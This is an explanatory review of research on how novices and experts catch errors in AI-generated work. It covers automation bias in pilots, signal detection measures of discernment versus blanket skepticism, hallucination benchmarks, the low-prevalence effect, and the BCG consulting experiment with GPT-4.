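# Novice and expert detection of errors in AI assistance for knowledge work

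## What counts as catching an AI error, and who counts as an expert

Office workers now hand much of their drafting to AI systems built on large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, which can produce a memo, a market analysis or a literature review on request. The person who asked for the draft usually stays responsible for it, so they have to notice when it is wrong. Researchers in psychology, management, law and computer science have studied how well people do this, and whether people who know the subject do it better. They build on older research on pilots and other operators who supervise automatic equipment.

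In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, published a collection of test assignments called the Legal Agent Benchmark. One of them asks an AI system to report on change-of-control provisions ahead of a fictional acquisition. These contract clauses give a customer, lender or landlord certain rights if the company gets a new owner. The instructions are short, and the files mix important documents with peripheral ones. According to Clawdbytes' *Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), a summary of the launch, the files for this task contain nine hidden legal issues, and graders score the report against 57 criteria. A clean, well-organized memo that dealt correctly with eight of the nine issues and contained no false statements would still be a wrong answer, because the buyer might sign without knowing about the ninth. Harvey says a report that finds eight risks out of ten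 "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete".

To catch the mistake, the lawyer reviewing the memo first has to suspect that something is missing, although nothing on the page looks odd. The lawyer then has to open the contracts, not just reread the memo, and judge what turns up. The ninth contract may never use the words "change of control" and may only forbid assignment "by operation of law", and it takes some legal training to see that a merger could fall under that phrase. Finally, the lawyer has to correct the memo or tell the partner that the closing must wait. A reviewer can fail at any of these steps, and because the memo goes out unchanged each time, an observer cannot tell which step failed. Researchers also differ in which step they score. Some ask participants to mark errors, while others grade only the finished work and so count a participant who noticed a problem but let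 it pass as having missed it.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they flag. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error but also flags every correct output. Blanket skepticism is a milder form of this, in which a reviewer flags more outputs of every kind without getting better at telling right from wrong. Discernment is the ability to tell them apart. Psychologists measure it with a statistic called d′, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence of error a person wants before flagging. Researchers need to know where the errors are to calculate any of these measures, so many experiments use planted errors, which are mistakes researchers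 put into AI output on purpose.

### Errors that a search can settle, and errors that it cannot

Invented facts and sources are the easiest errors to catch, at least in principle. A person with no legal training can search a database for a cited court case and find nothing there. Developers have tried to remove such errors by having the system retrieve real documents before it answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) assessed commercial legal research tools that work this way. They still hallucinated, meaning they gave false or unsupported output, on at least one query in six, according to *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary of the research. Those tools are now several model generations old. Retrieval also makes possible an error that is harder to catch, in which the cited case is real but does not support the claim. Finding the case in a database then gives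 false reassurance, and the reviewer has to read and understand the case to catch the error.

Checking sources won't reveal a wrong conclusion drawn from correct data. A memo might quote a lease word for word, cite the right page, and still conclude that the buyer doesn't need the landlord's consent when the buyer does. To catch the error, the reviewer must know how to reason from the clause to the conclusion. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that a user without that knowledge cannot tell whether an output is sound and may not recognize a failure even after it has happened. The article provides no measurements, but it is hard to see how its argument could be false for errors of this type.

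An omission leaves nothing on the page to look up. Some omissions can be caught through diligence alone, as when a clerk compares a memo with the index of the files and finds a contract that the memo never mentions. Catching others requires already having an idea of what a complete answer would contain. The mix of errors in a study therefore partly determines its result. Subject knowledge will make little difference if every planted error is a fabricated reference, since patience is enough to catch those, but a layperson may be unable to catch bad inferences however hard they try.

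### Four meanings of expertise

The people whom studies call experts may differ from novices in domain expertise, seniority, baseline skill or AI experience. Domain expertise is knowledge and practice in the subject of the task, such as accounting or radiology. Seniority is rank or years in the job. It is easy to find in personnel files, which makes it a tempting but rough stand-in for domain expertise. For example, a partner who has spent ten years looking after clients may know less about current lease clauses than a third-year associate. Baseline skill is how well a person does the task, or a similar one, without AI. AI experience is familiarity with AI tools, and a person can have plenty of it without any domain expertise.

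Results for one kind of expertise do not carry over to another, because each kind helps at a different point. Someone who uses AI every day may have a good sense of where drafts tend to go wrong, and so may know which contract to check, but be unable to interpret the clause. Seniority makes it easier to reject a draft, but it may also mean that somebody else does the checking. Baseline skill usually ranks people within a single profession. If the better half of a group of consultants caught no more errors than the other half, that would not show how either half compares with people who have never worked as consultants. Experience with AI also goes out of date. Users learn the jagged frontier, the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks of similar apparent difficulty that it does badly, for the system they use, and the next system has a different one.

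Even domain expertise may apply only narrowly. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts do worse than novices on problems that resemble their own field but work differently underneath. Mars proposes that familiar vocabulary triggers the expert's usual pattern recognition, which feels the same whether it is right or wrong, so the expert sees no reason to check. Novices, in this account, lack those patterns and proceed more carefully. Mars presents no new data, and the claim that experts "reliably" underperform on such problems is stronger than a theoretical paper can support. The paper does identify a risk for studies that give "professionals" tasks at the edge of their profession.

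Distrust of AI is different from knowledge of the subject or the tools. A person with neither kind of knowledge can still be wary of every machine-written sentence, and will look like an expert in an experiment that scores only the share of errors caught.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Psychologists encountered the same problem in aircraft long before language models. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced it to a mental shortcut in which people use the machine's cues in place of a careful search. They distinguished commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from omission errors, in which a person overlooks an event because the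 machine did not flag it.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that isolates the effect of a computerized aid. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation, keeping a target centered with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had the aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the contrary evidence was on the same screen, and almost a quarter followed all six.

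Overall, students who had the aid did better than those who did not, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68. They relied on the aid even though they underrated it, estimating its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. It is unclear whether the more distrustful students made fewer errors. In Skitka's table, higher estimates of the aid's failures are associated with fewer errors, but the same correlations are described in the text as running the other way.

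In a follow-up with 144 students, adding a second crew member made no difference. Neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's advice or displaying the word "Verify" next to it on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on the number of events they missed.

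Professional pilots, like novice students, can fail to catch an automation error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the engine-alert display gave a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier (2009) reports in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that some pilots justified the shutdown by "remembering" several confirming indicators that had never been there.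 She concludes that experience "can work against a pilot", who may see what he or she expects to see. Pilots who reported a stronger sense of accountability checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, although this is a correlation and may only show that careful people describe themselves as accountable.

The pilots had the domain expertise, since they gave the right answer on paper, but they did not check the warning when it came. The experiment thus shows that professional knowledge is not enough by itself. It cannot settle whether professionals do better than novices, because no novices flew those scenarios and the students worked on a different and simpler task. The comparison with office work is also imperfect. A pilot who believes that an engine is burning has a reason to hurry that a lawyer with a memo lacks, but the pilot only had to glance at the instruments, while the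 lawyer's check may take an afternoon.

### How often current models are wrong

The cockpit aid in Skitka's experiment failed at a known and constant rate, but a language model's error rate depends heavily on the model and the task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as business, law and health, and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it answered partially or refused to answer. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it does not know, rather than how often it is wrong overall. In fall 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

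A reviewer cares more about the share of all answers that are wrong, which can be calculated from the other published figures. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which together with its 11% rate implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave more right answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) records that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top places for accuracy by mid-November. All these figures come from questions that are difficult even for leading models, and everyday requests should produce fewer errors.

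Invented material has become rare in work that models base on supplied documents. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' own version of the legal benchmark, compares each piece of legal work with its source files, and the best result is 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about three per hundred tasks. But when the firm launched the first version of this test, it reported that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 14.2% of tasks. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and later models may do much better. Still, given the gap between these results, most errors in such work are probably omissions or misjudgments rather than inventions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. If this pattern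 holds, the errors that anybody could find with a search are disappearing faster than those that take knowledge of the subject to find.

### The price of a check

As serious errors become rarer, checking each document for them becomes harder to justify. Let *p* be the chance that a document contains a serious error, *q* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. A check is worth doing when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose a check takes twenty minutes and always finds the error. If one document in six contains an error, the reviewer finds one for every two hours of work on average. If three in a hundred do, finding one takes about eleven hours, and the same check is worth doing only if the loss is more than five times as large.

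Reviewers decide whether to check from experience rather than by calculation, and in their experience some thirty documents in a row turn out fine. That experience makes the AI seem more reliable than it is, since an error they miss looks like another correct document until a client finds it. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Some of that reliance is surely careless, and some is reasonable under the inequality, as with an internal note on which little depends. But *L* can be hard to judge from the draft, and the memo with the missing contract looks like all the others.

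Warnings are also less useful when errors are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 memos contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the good memos. The reviewer flags 24 bad memos and 97 good ones, so about four in five flags are mistaken. Colleagues who have to follow up on them may well start ignoring them.

It is also hard to know when a check is finished. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, on what she calls the verification burden. Feigh's point is that a writer generally knows when a draft is done, but a checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take. Domain expertise should help a reviewer decide which clause to read first. But an expert's time also costs more, and a firm that has bought an AI system to save that time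 has a reason not to have experts check the output.

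## How to measure error detection apart from general distrust

Discernment and the criterion are measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research. A radar operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise, and a reviewer of AI output makes a similar decision each time they accept or flag a draft. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats overseeing AI as this kind of detection task.

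Each judgment has one of four outcomes. The reviewer can flag a wrong output (a hit) or let it pass (a miss), and can flag a right output (a false alarm) or let it pass (a correct rejection). Two rates cover all four outcomes. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that are flagged, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that are flagged, and the rest are correct rejections. Overall accuracy is much less informative, because if 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything unread is right 95% of the time.

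### From two rates to d′ and c

Suppose each output looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, though some look fine and some right outputs look odd. In the simplest version of the theory, the levels of suspicion for right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer flags an output, measured from halfway between the peaks. It is positive for reviewers who need strong evidence before flagging and negative for those who flag readily.

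Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but the two rates are enough to calculate d′ and c. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, namely the point with that share of the curve below it. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The catch rate is the part of the wrong-output curve that lies beyond the criterion, so z(catch rate) equals d′/2 − c. By the same reasoning, z(false-alarm rate) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c. This gives the usual formulas, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are a common reference:

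d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the scores of an AI system they had built to rate teaching videos. The system ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a model from the generation before Gemini 4. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each quality, marked how far they agreed on a five-point scale, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away from the original. They told participants that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

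If the two lowest levels of agreement count as a flag, the experts flagged 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of 80 correct scores. Since z(44%) is −0.15 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is about 1.13 and c about 0.72. The experts could tell wrong scores from right ones much better than chance, but they needed a lot of evidence before objecting.

The table compares three reviewers who each read 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The first has the same d′ and c as before, the second is equally discerning but more skeptical, and the third is more discerning but raises as many false alarms as the first.

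| Reviewer | d′ | c | Errors caught, of 50 | Right outputs flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in EduPanel | 1.13 | 0.72 | 22 | 95 | 19% |
| More skeptical | 1.13 | 0 | about 36 | about 272 | 12% |
| More discerning | 2.00 | 0.28 | about 38 | 95 | 29% |

The skeptical reviewer makes 14 extra catches but raises 177 extra false alarms, while the discerning reviewer makes 16 extra catches with no extra false alarms. A study that scored only the catch rate would miss this difference, because the two reviewers catch nearly the same number of errors.

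The bell curves are an idealization, though they fit the EduPanel data fairly well. Dong and colleagues also compared planted errors with correct scores using a measure that does not depend on the experts' cutoff between agreeing and disagreeing. A planted error received lower agreement than a correct score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two equally wide bell curves with a d′ of 1.13 predict 79%.

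The same experts' discernment rose with the size of the error. They caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, which gives d′ values of 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41. A d′ therefore depends on the errors as well as the reviewer, and may be higher in one experiment only because its planted errors were easier to spot.

The experiment also provides little evidence about domain expertise, because Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that nobody could recognize without knowledge from outside the video. One unplanted mistake suggests how participants might have handled such errors. A biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video without the AI. One commented that they did not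 know enough biology to judge.

In a small experiment, a reviewer may raise no false alarms, and z is infinite for a false-alarm rate of 0%. A common correction counts zero false alarms in N right outputs as half of one, for a rate of 1/(2N). With 80 right outputs, z is then about −2.50, but with only 10 it is −1.64. Two reviewers with the same catch rate and no false alarms would differ by 0.85 in d′ just because one of them saw more right outputs.

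### Blanket skepticism in practice

Studies of AI advice often find a high catch rate but little discernment. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI systems gave verdicts on individual cases rather than drafting documents. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they rejected 80% of its wrong advice but also 66% of its correct advice, so the 80% figure alone would overstate how well they detected errors.

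Berger and colleagues define a hit as following correct advice, so their c has the opposite sign. If rejecting advice counts as flagging an error, their pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. Their participants' catch rate is almost double that of the EduPanel experts, but their discernment is less than half. The comparison is rough because the Berger figures cover only cases where the person already disagreed with the AI.

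For comparison, the researchers calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's advice, settled each disagreement. These tiebreakers sided against the AI 47% of the time when it was wrong and 29% of the time when it was right. Their d′ works out to about 0.48, hardly better than that of the people who received advice, but their c is about +0.31, which indicates a reluctance to overrule the AI. Final decisions were still 4.45 percentage points more accurate across the datasets. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, this reluctance improved accuracy even without much more ability to tell when the AI was wrong.

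In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in discernment or in readiness to accept advice. They compared baseline skill among people doing the same task, which does not test whether professionals in particular reject too much good advice.

Research on misinformation shows the same two tendencies. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, a difference of 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false stories than at believing true ones, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations. Warnings can strengthen this second tendency. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues,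 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The interventions reduced false beliefs but also increased skepticism. Any training in how AI fails could have the same side effect.

### How skeptical a reviewer should be

Skepticism is sometimes the right policy. Let *p* again be the chance of an error and *L* the loss if it gets through, and let *k* be the loss from a false alarm, such as an hour of a colleague's time. Flagging an output is worthwhile when the odds that it is wrong exceed *k*/*L*. Before reading, those odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Reading multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a wrong output is to seem this suspicious as a correct one.

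For two equal bell curves, an impression *x*, measured from the midpoint, has a likelihood ratio of e to the power d′*x*. The reviewer should therefore flag once d′*x* exceeds the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p* × *k*/*L*, which puts the best criterion at:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × *k*/*L* ]

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the same equal-width model to people who work with automated aids and likewise defines the best criterion as the one with the highest expected payoff.

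With 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The skeptic's criterion of zero is ideal if a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The EduPanel experts' criterion of 0.72 would be ideal if a missed error were about eight and a half times as bad. If a law firm considers a missed error 50 times as bad, the best c for a reviewer with the experts' discernment is −0.86. That reviewer would catch about 46 of the 50 errors and wrongly flag about 580 of the 950 good outputs, so the firm might as well have someone redo most of the work. A reviewer with a d′ of 2, using the best criterion for the same firm, would catch 47 errors and wrongly flag about 290 good outputs, half as many.

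The formula also implies that as AI errors become rarer, reviewers who use the best criterion will catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a missed error is still 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but only 10 outputs in 1,000 are now wrong. The best criterion for the less discerning reviewer rises from 0 to 1.46, and the share of errors they catch falls from about seven in ten to two in ten. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 would still catch nearly six in ten.

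### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The clearest evidence comes from visual search, in which participants look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original finding by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

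Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see which part of performance changes when targets become rare. The criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target, rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift. Discernment, the ability to tell targets from distractors, did not change reliably. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, since the smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

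Professional training does not seem to prevent the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers), and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which both professions showed the effect. The effect is also hard to remedy. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, led people to find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. In the theory's terms, the bursts lowered the criterion but did not change discernment.

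It is uncertain how far this effect carries over to documents. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, it was stronger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Office reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, which might protect them to some extent. In some categorization tasks without feedback, people even do the reverse and broaden their definition of a target as real ones become scarce. A reviewer who receives better and better drafts might then start flagging matters of style. On the other hand, the feedback that reviewers do receive is lopsided, because colleagues quickly complain about false alarms but reviewers hear nothing about the errors they miss.

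Lapses of attention can also look like a change of criterion. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most of the misses to such lapses. Suppose the skeptic from the table stops paying attention during a quarter of the outputs and lets all of those pass. Their catch rate falls from 71% to 54% and their false-alarm rate from 29% to 21%. The formulas then give a d′ of 0.88 and a c of 0.35, the results expected from a less knowledgeable and more trusting person. A manager might respond with more training in the subject when the problem is attention.

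### Steady accuracy, fewer corrections

A single accuracy figure may not show a change in how people respond to errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 items, ranging from factual questions to deciding whether an AI system was deceiving someone. Some workers had no help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short rationale, or worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in. The human answer to each item was the most common answer among three workers.

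Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. On items that Sonnet got wrong on its own, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with its candidates. On items that Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with its subtasks. On items that the models got right, assisted workers did better than unassisted ones, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. These gains and losses nearly canceled out in the average, but the losses are the main concern for an organization that employs people to catch the model's mistakes.

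Showing workers the right answer among the candidates did not help much. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, workers who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on a set about preferred replies in conversations. They did not know which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they cannot have been deferring to its ranking. Sonnet's wrong answers may have been more convincing.

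One part of the study comes close to a signal detection task. Workers judged whether detailed plans for robots were safe. They identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini. With help, they also correctly judged more of the safe plans to be safe. A higher criterion for calling a plan unsafe would produce both changes, so these results don't by themselves show whether workers became worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

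Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational and do not claim that the assistance caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned workers at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also sorted items by the answer each model gave on its own, which was not always the answer the workers saw. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. The drop in corrections is hard to dismiss because it is large and appears with both kinds of help, but a randomized experiment could still find a smaller one. The participants were crowd workers, so the results also do not show how specialists would have done.

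### Work without a list of items

Signal detection theory requires a defined set of items to judge, and a memo can be divided into items in more than one way. Suppose a reviewer wrongly objects to five passages in a memo of 200 sentences and 40 paragraphs. The false-alarm rate is 2.5% if counted by sentence, but 12.5% if counted by paragraph and each objection falls in a different one. With the catch rate held fixed, that choice changes d′ by 0.81, more than the gap between the EduPanel experts' results on the smallest and largest planted errors. Omissions are even harder to count, because there is no obvious way to number the things the memo was right to leave out. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking reviewers to judge each document as a whole, but then a reviewer who rejects a flawed memo for the wrong reason gets credit for catching the error.

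The simple theory also treats the reviewer's impression as fixed, but a lawyer can improve it by reading the contracts. Detecting errors in office work depends on effort as well as knowledge. An expert who skims and a novice who reads every clause might have the same d′, so researchers could not tell from d′ alone whether a reviewer lacked time or training. To separate the two, they would have to record what people looked at or give everyone the same evidence.

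Even a perfect d′ would show only that reviewers can tell errors from correct advice, not that they act on the difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and also "act upon that discrimination". The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine, for example, knew when asked on paper that the warning alone was not enough reason to do so.

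In EduPanel, participants revised their own scores in 21% of the cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of those where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognized a bad score without changing their own. Keeping their score was reasonable if they had already scored the video sensibly and the AI's score looked wrong. But these participants had made their own judgment before they saw the AI's. When the AI writes the first draft, a mistake that the reviewer notices but doesn't correct still reaches the client.

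## The consulting experiment

In May and June 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) completed realistic consulting tasks for an experiment, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the results. The working paper, released in September 2023, introduced the term "jagged frontier". The journal *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026, almost three years after the experiment.

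The participants were volunteers, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The researchers gave 385 of them a set of tasks that GPT-4 did well and the other 373 a case that it got wrong. Everyone first solved a similar task without AI, as a measure of baseline skill. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it. All the AI users had GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023.

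BCG gave the consultants reasons to try hard. Everyone who made an honest effort earned a credit toward the annual bonus, except the bottom 5%, who lost it. The firm also named the top 20% to their supervisors. It did not reward anyone for finishing early.

On the tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing new shoes and writing a press release, AI users completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster, and graders rated the quality of their work about 32% higher. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) puts the improvement at 31% for the less skilled half of the consultants and 11% for the more skilled half. BCG's own report on the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), found that answers tended to rank lower the further they departed from GPT-4's text. This may be because weaker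 consultants edited more, but rewriting everything would probably have taken these participants extra time without improving their answers.

### A spreadsheet that looked complete

The other 373 consultants wrote a note to the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with three brands: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. The chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had up to an hour and were given a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had to choose one brand, support the choice with figures or quotations, and suggest ways to improve the brand.

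The designers started from the kind of case that BCG uses in job interviews. They made the spreadsheet look sufficient for comparing the brands, but the accompanying interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. To give an invented example, only the head of sales might mention that a brand's sales jumped because of a single large order. The researchers tested and revised the case several times until GPT-4, given the instructions, the figures and the interviews, recommended the wrong brand on its first attempt.

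A consultant who pasted in the files thus received a wrong recommendation, along with an argument for it and a plan. According to Harvard Business School, GPT-4 had handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. Checking its figures against the spreadsheet would therefore have turned up no mistakes. To find the error, the consultant had to read the interviews, notice the remark that mattered and work out the ranking again. The two files contained everything needed to do this.

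### Right less often, and sooner

BCG consultants graded each recommendation as right or wrong. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a second grader, and its grades matched the consultants' in more than 97% of cases.

| Group | Consultants | Right brand | Average time | Coherence of the note (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
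| GPT-4 and overview | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Twenty of the 129 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, compared with 85 of the 244 who had it, so AI users were more than twice as likely to be wrong. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy is about 4 to 24 percentage points with GPT-4 alone and about 14 to 35 with GPT-4 and the overview.

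The researchers assigned the groups at random, so about 84% of the AI users would presumably have solved the case on their own. The results imply that at least one in six of those people got it wrong because they had GPT-4, and nearly three in ten if they also had the overview. The true shares are higher if the AI also helped some of the others get the right answer.

Candelon and colleagues add that many participants, in informal conversations, called GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. Unlike the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine they believed was on fire, these consultants had time to doubt it. Those with the overview handed in their notes with more than half of their hour left. They saved some time by typing less, so finishing early does not prove that they skipped the interviews.

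The 70.6% includes every consultant who reached the right brand, whether they spotted GPT-4's mistake, solved the case without looking at its answer, or prompted it until it reasoned better, so it is not quite a catch rate. (The researchers also kept the chat logs, which are discussed in the section on how professionals check AI work.) There is no false-alarm rate either, because everyone in this half of the experiment worked on a case that GPT-4 got wrong. The experiment therefore measures overreliance, but not how well consultants can tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones.

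### The group with the overview

The group that received the overview did worst. The journal article describes the overview as videos and documents on effective prompting. Candelon and colleagues describe a half-hour course in which participants also learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve business problems, saw an example of its reasoning going wrong, and heard that they should not rely on it heavily for such tasks. They then practiced with it on the case they had just solved alone.

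The overview group did 10.6 percentage points worse than the other AI users, but the evidence for this gap is much weaker than the evidence that both groups did worse than the consultants without AI. The p-value is between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on which other variables the analysis includes, so the gap is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the group sizes runs from about 1 point in the overview's favor to 22 points against it. The overview is therefore unlikely to have helped much, but it may have done no harm.

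If the harm was real, overconfidence could explain it, as Candelon and colleagues suggest. People who have just had a lesson may overestimate how well they can use the tool. The course may also have encouraged people to hand over more of the work to the AI. Those who took it finished almost five minutes sooner than the other AI users, a difference significant at the 5% level, and did slightly better work in the shoe tasks. Since the course combined prompting advice with warnings, the experiment cannot show what a warning alone would have done. In Skitka's flight simulation, explaining the two kinds of automation error did reduce the number of wrong instructions that students followed. A later section compares other attempts at training.

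### What a year at the firm was worth

Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than those who had been there longer. This estimate combines all three groups, including the one that had no AI, so it does not show whether experience protects people from AI errors.

The 12-point gap could arise in two ways. Newer consultants might do 12 points worse on the case with or without AI, which would mean that tenure helps people solve cases but gives no extra protection against a misleading draft. Or newer and longer-serving consultants might do equally well without AI, while the newer ones do 18 points worse with GPT-4. That would also average out to 12 points, because about two thirds of the participants had AI, but it would mean that tenure protects against AI errors.

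To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to estimate how much the tenure gap differs between people with and without GPT-4 (the interaction between tenure and AI), which they do not report. With groups this small, the estimate would have a standard error of about nine points, so a protective effect of less than about 17 points would not have reached significance. The same analysis also finds that native English speakers were about 10 points less likely to be right, which few people would take as evidence that AI misleads English speakers more easily.

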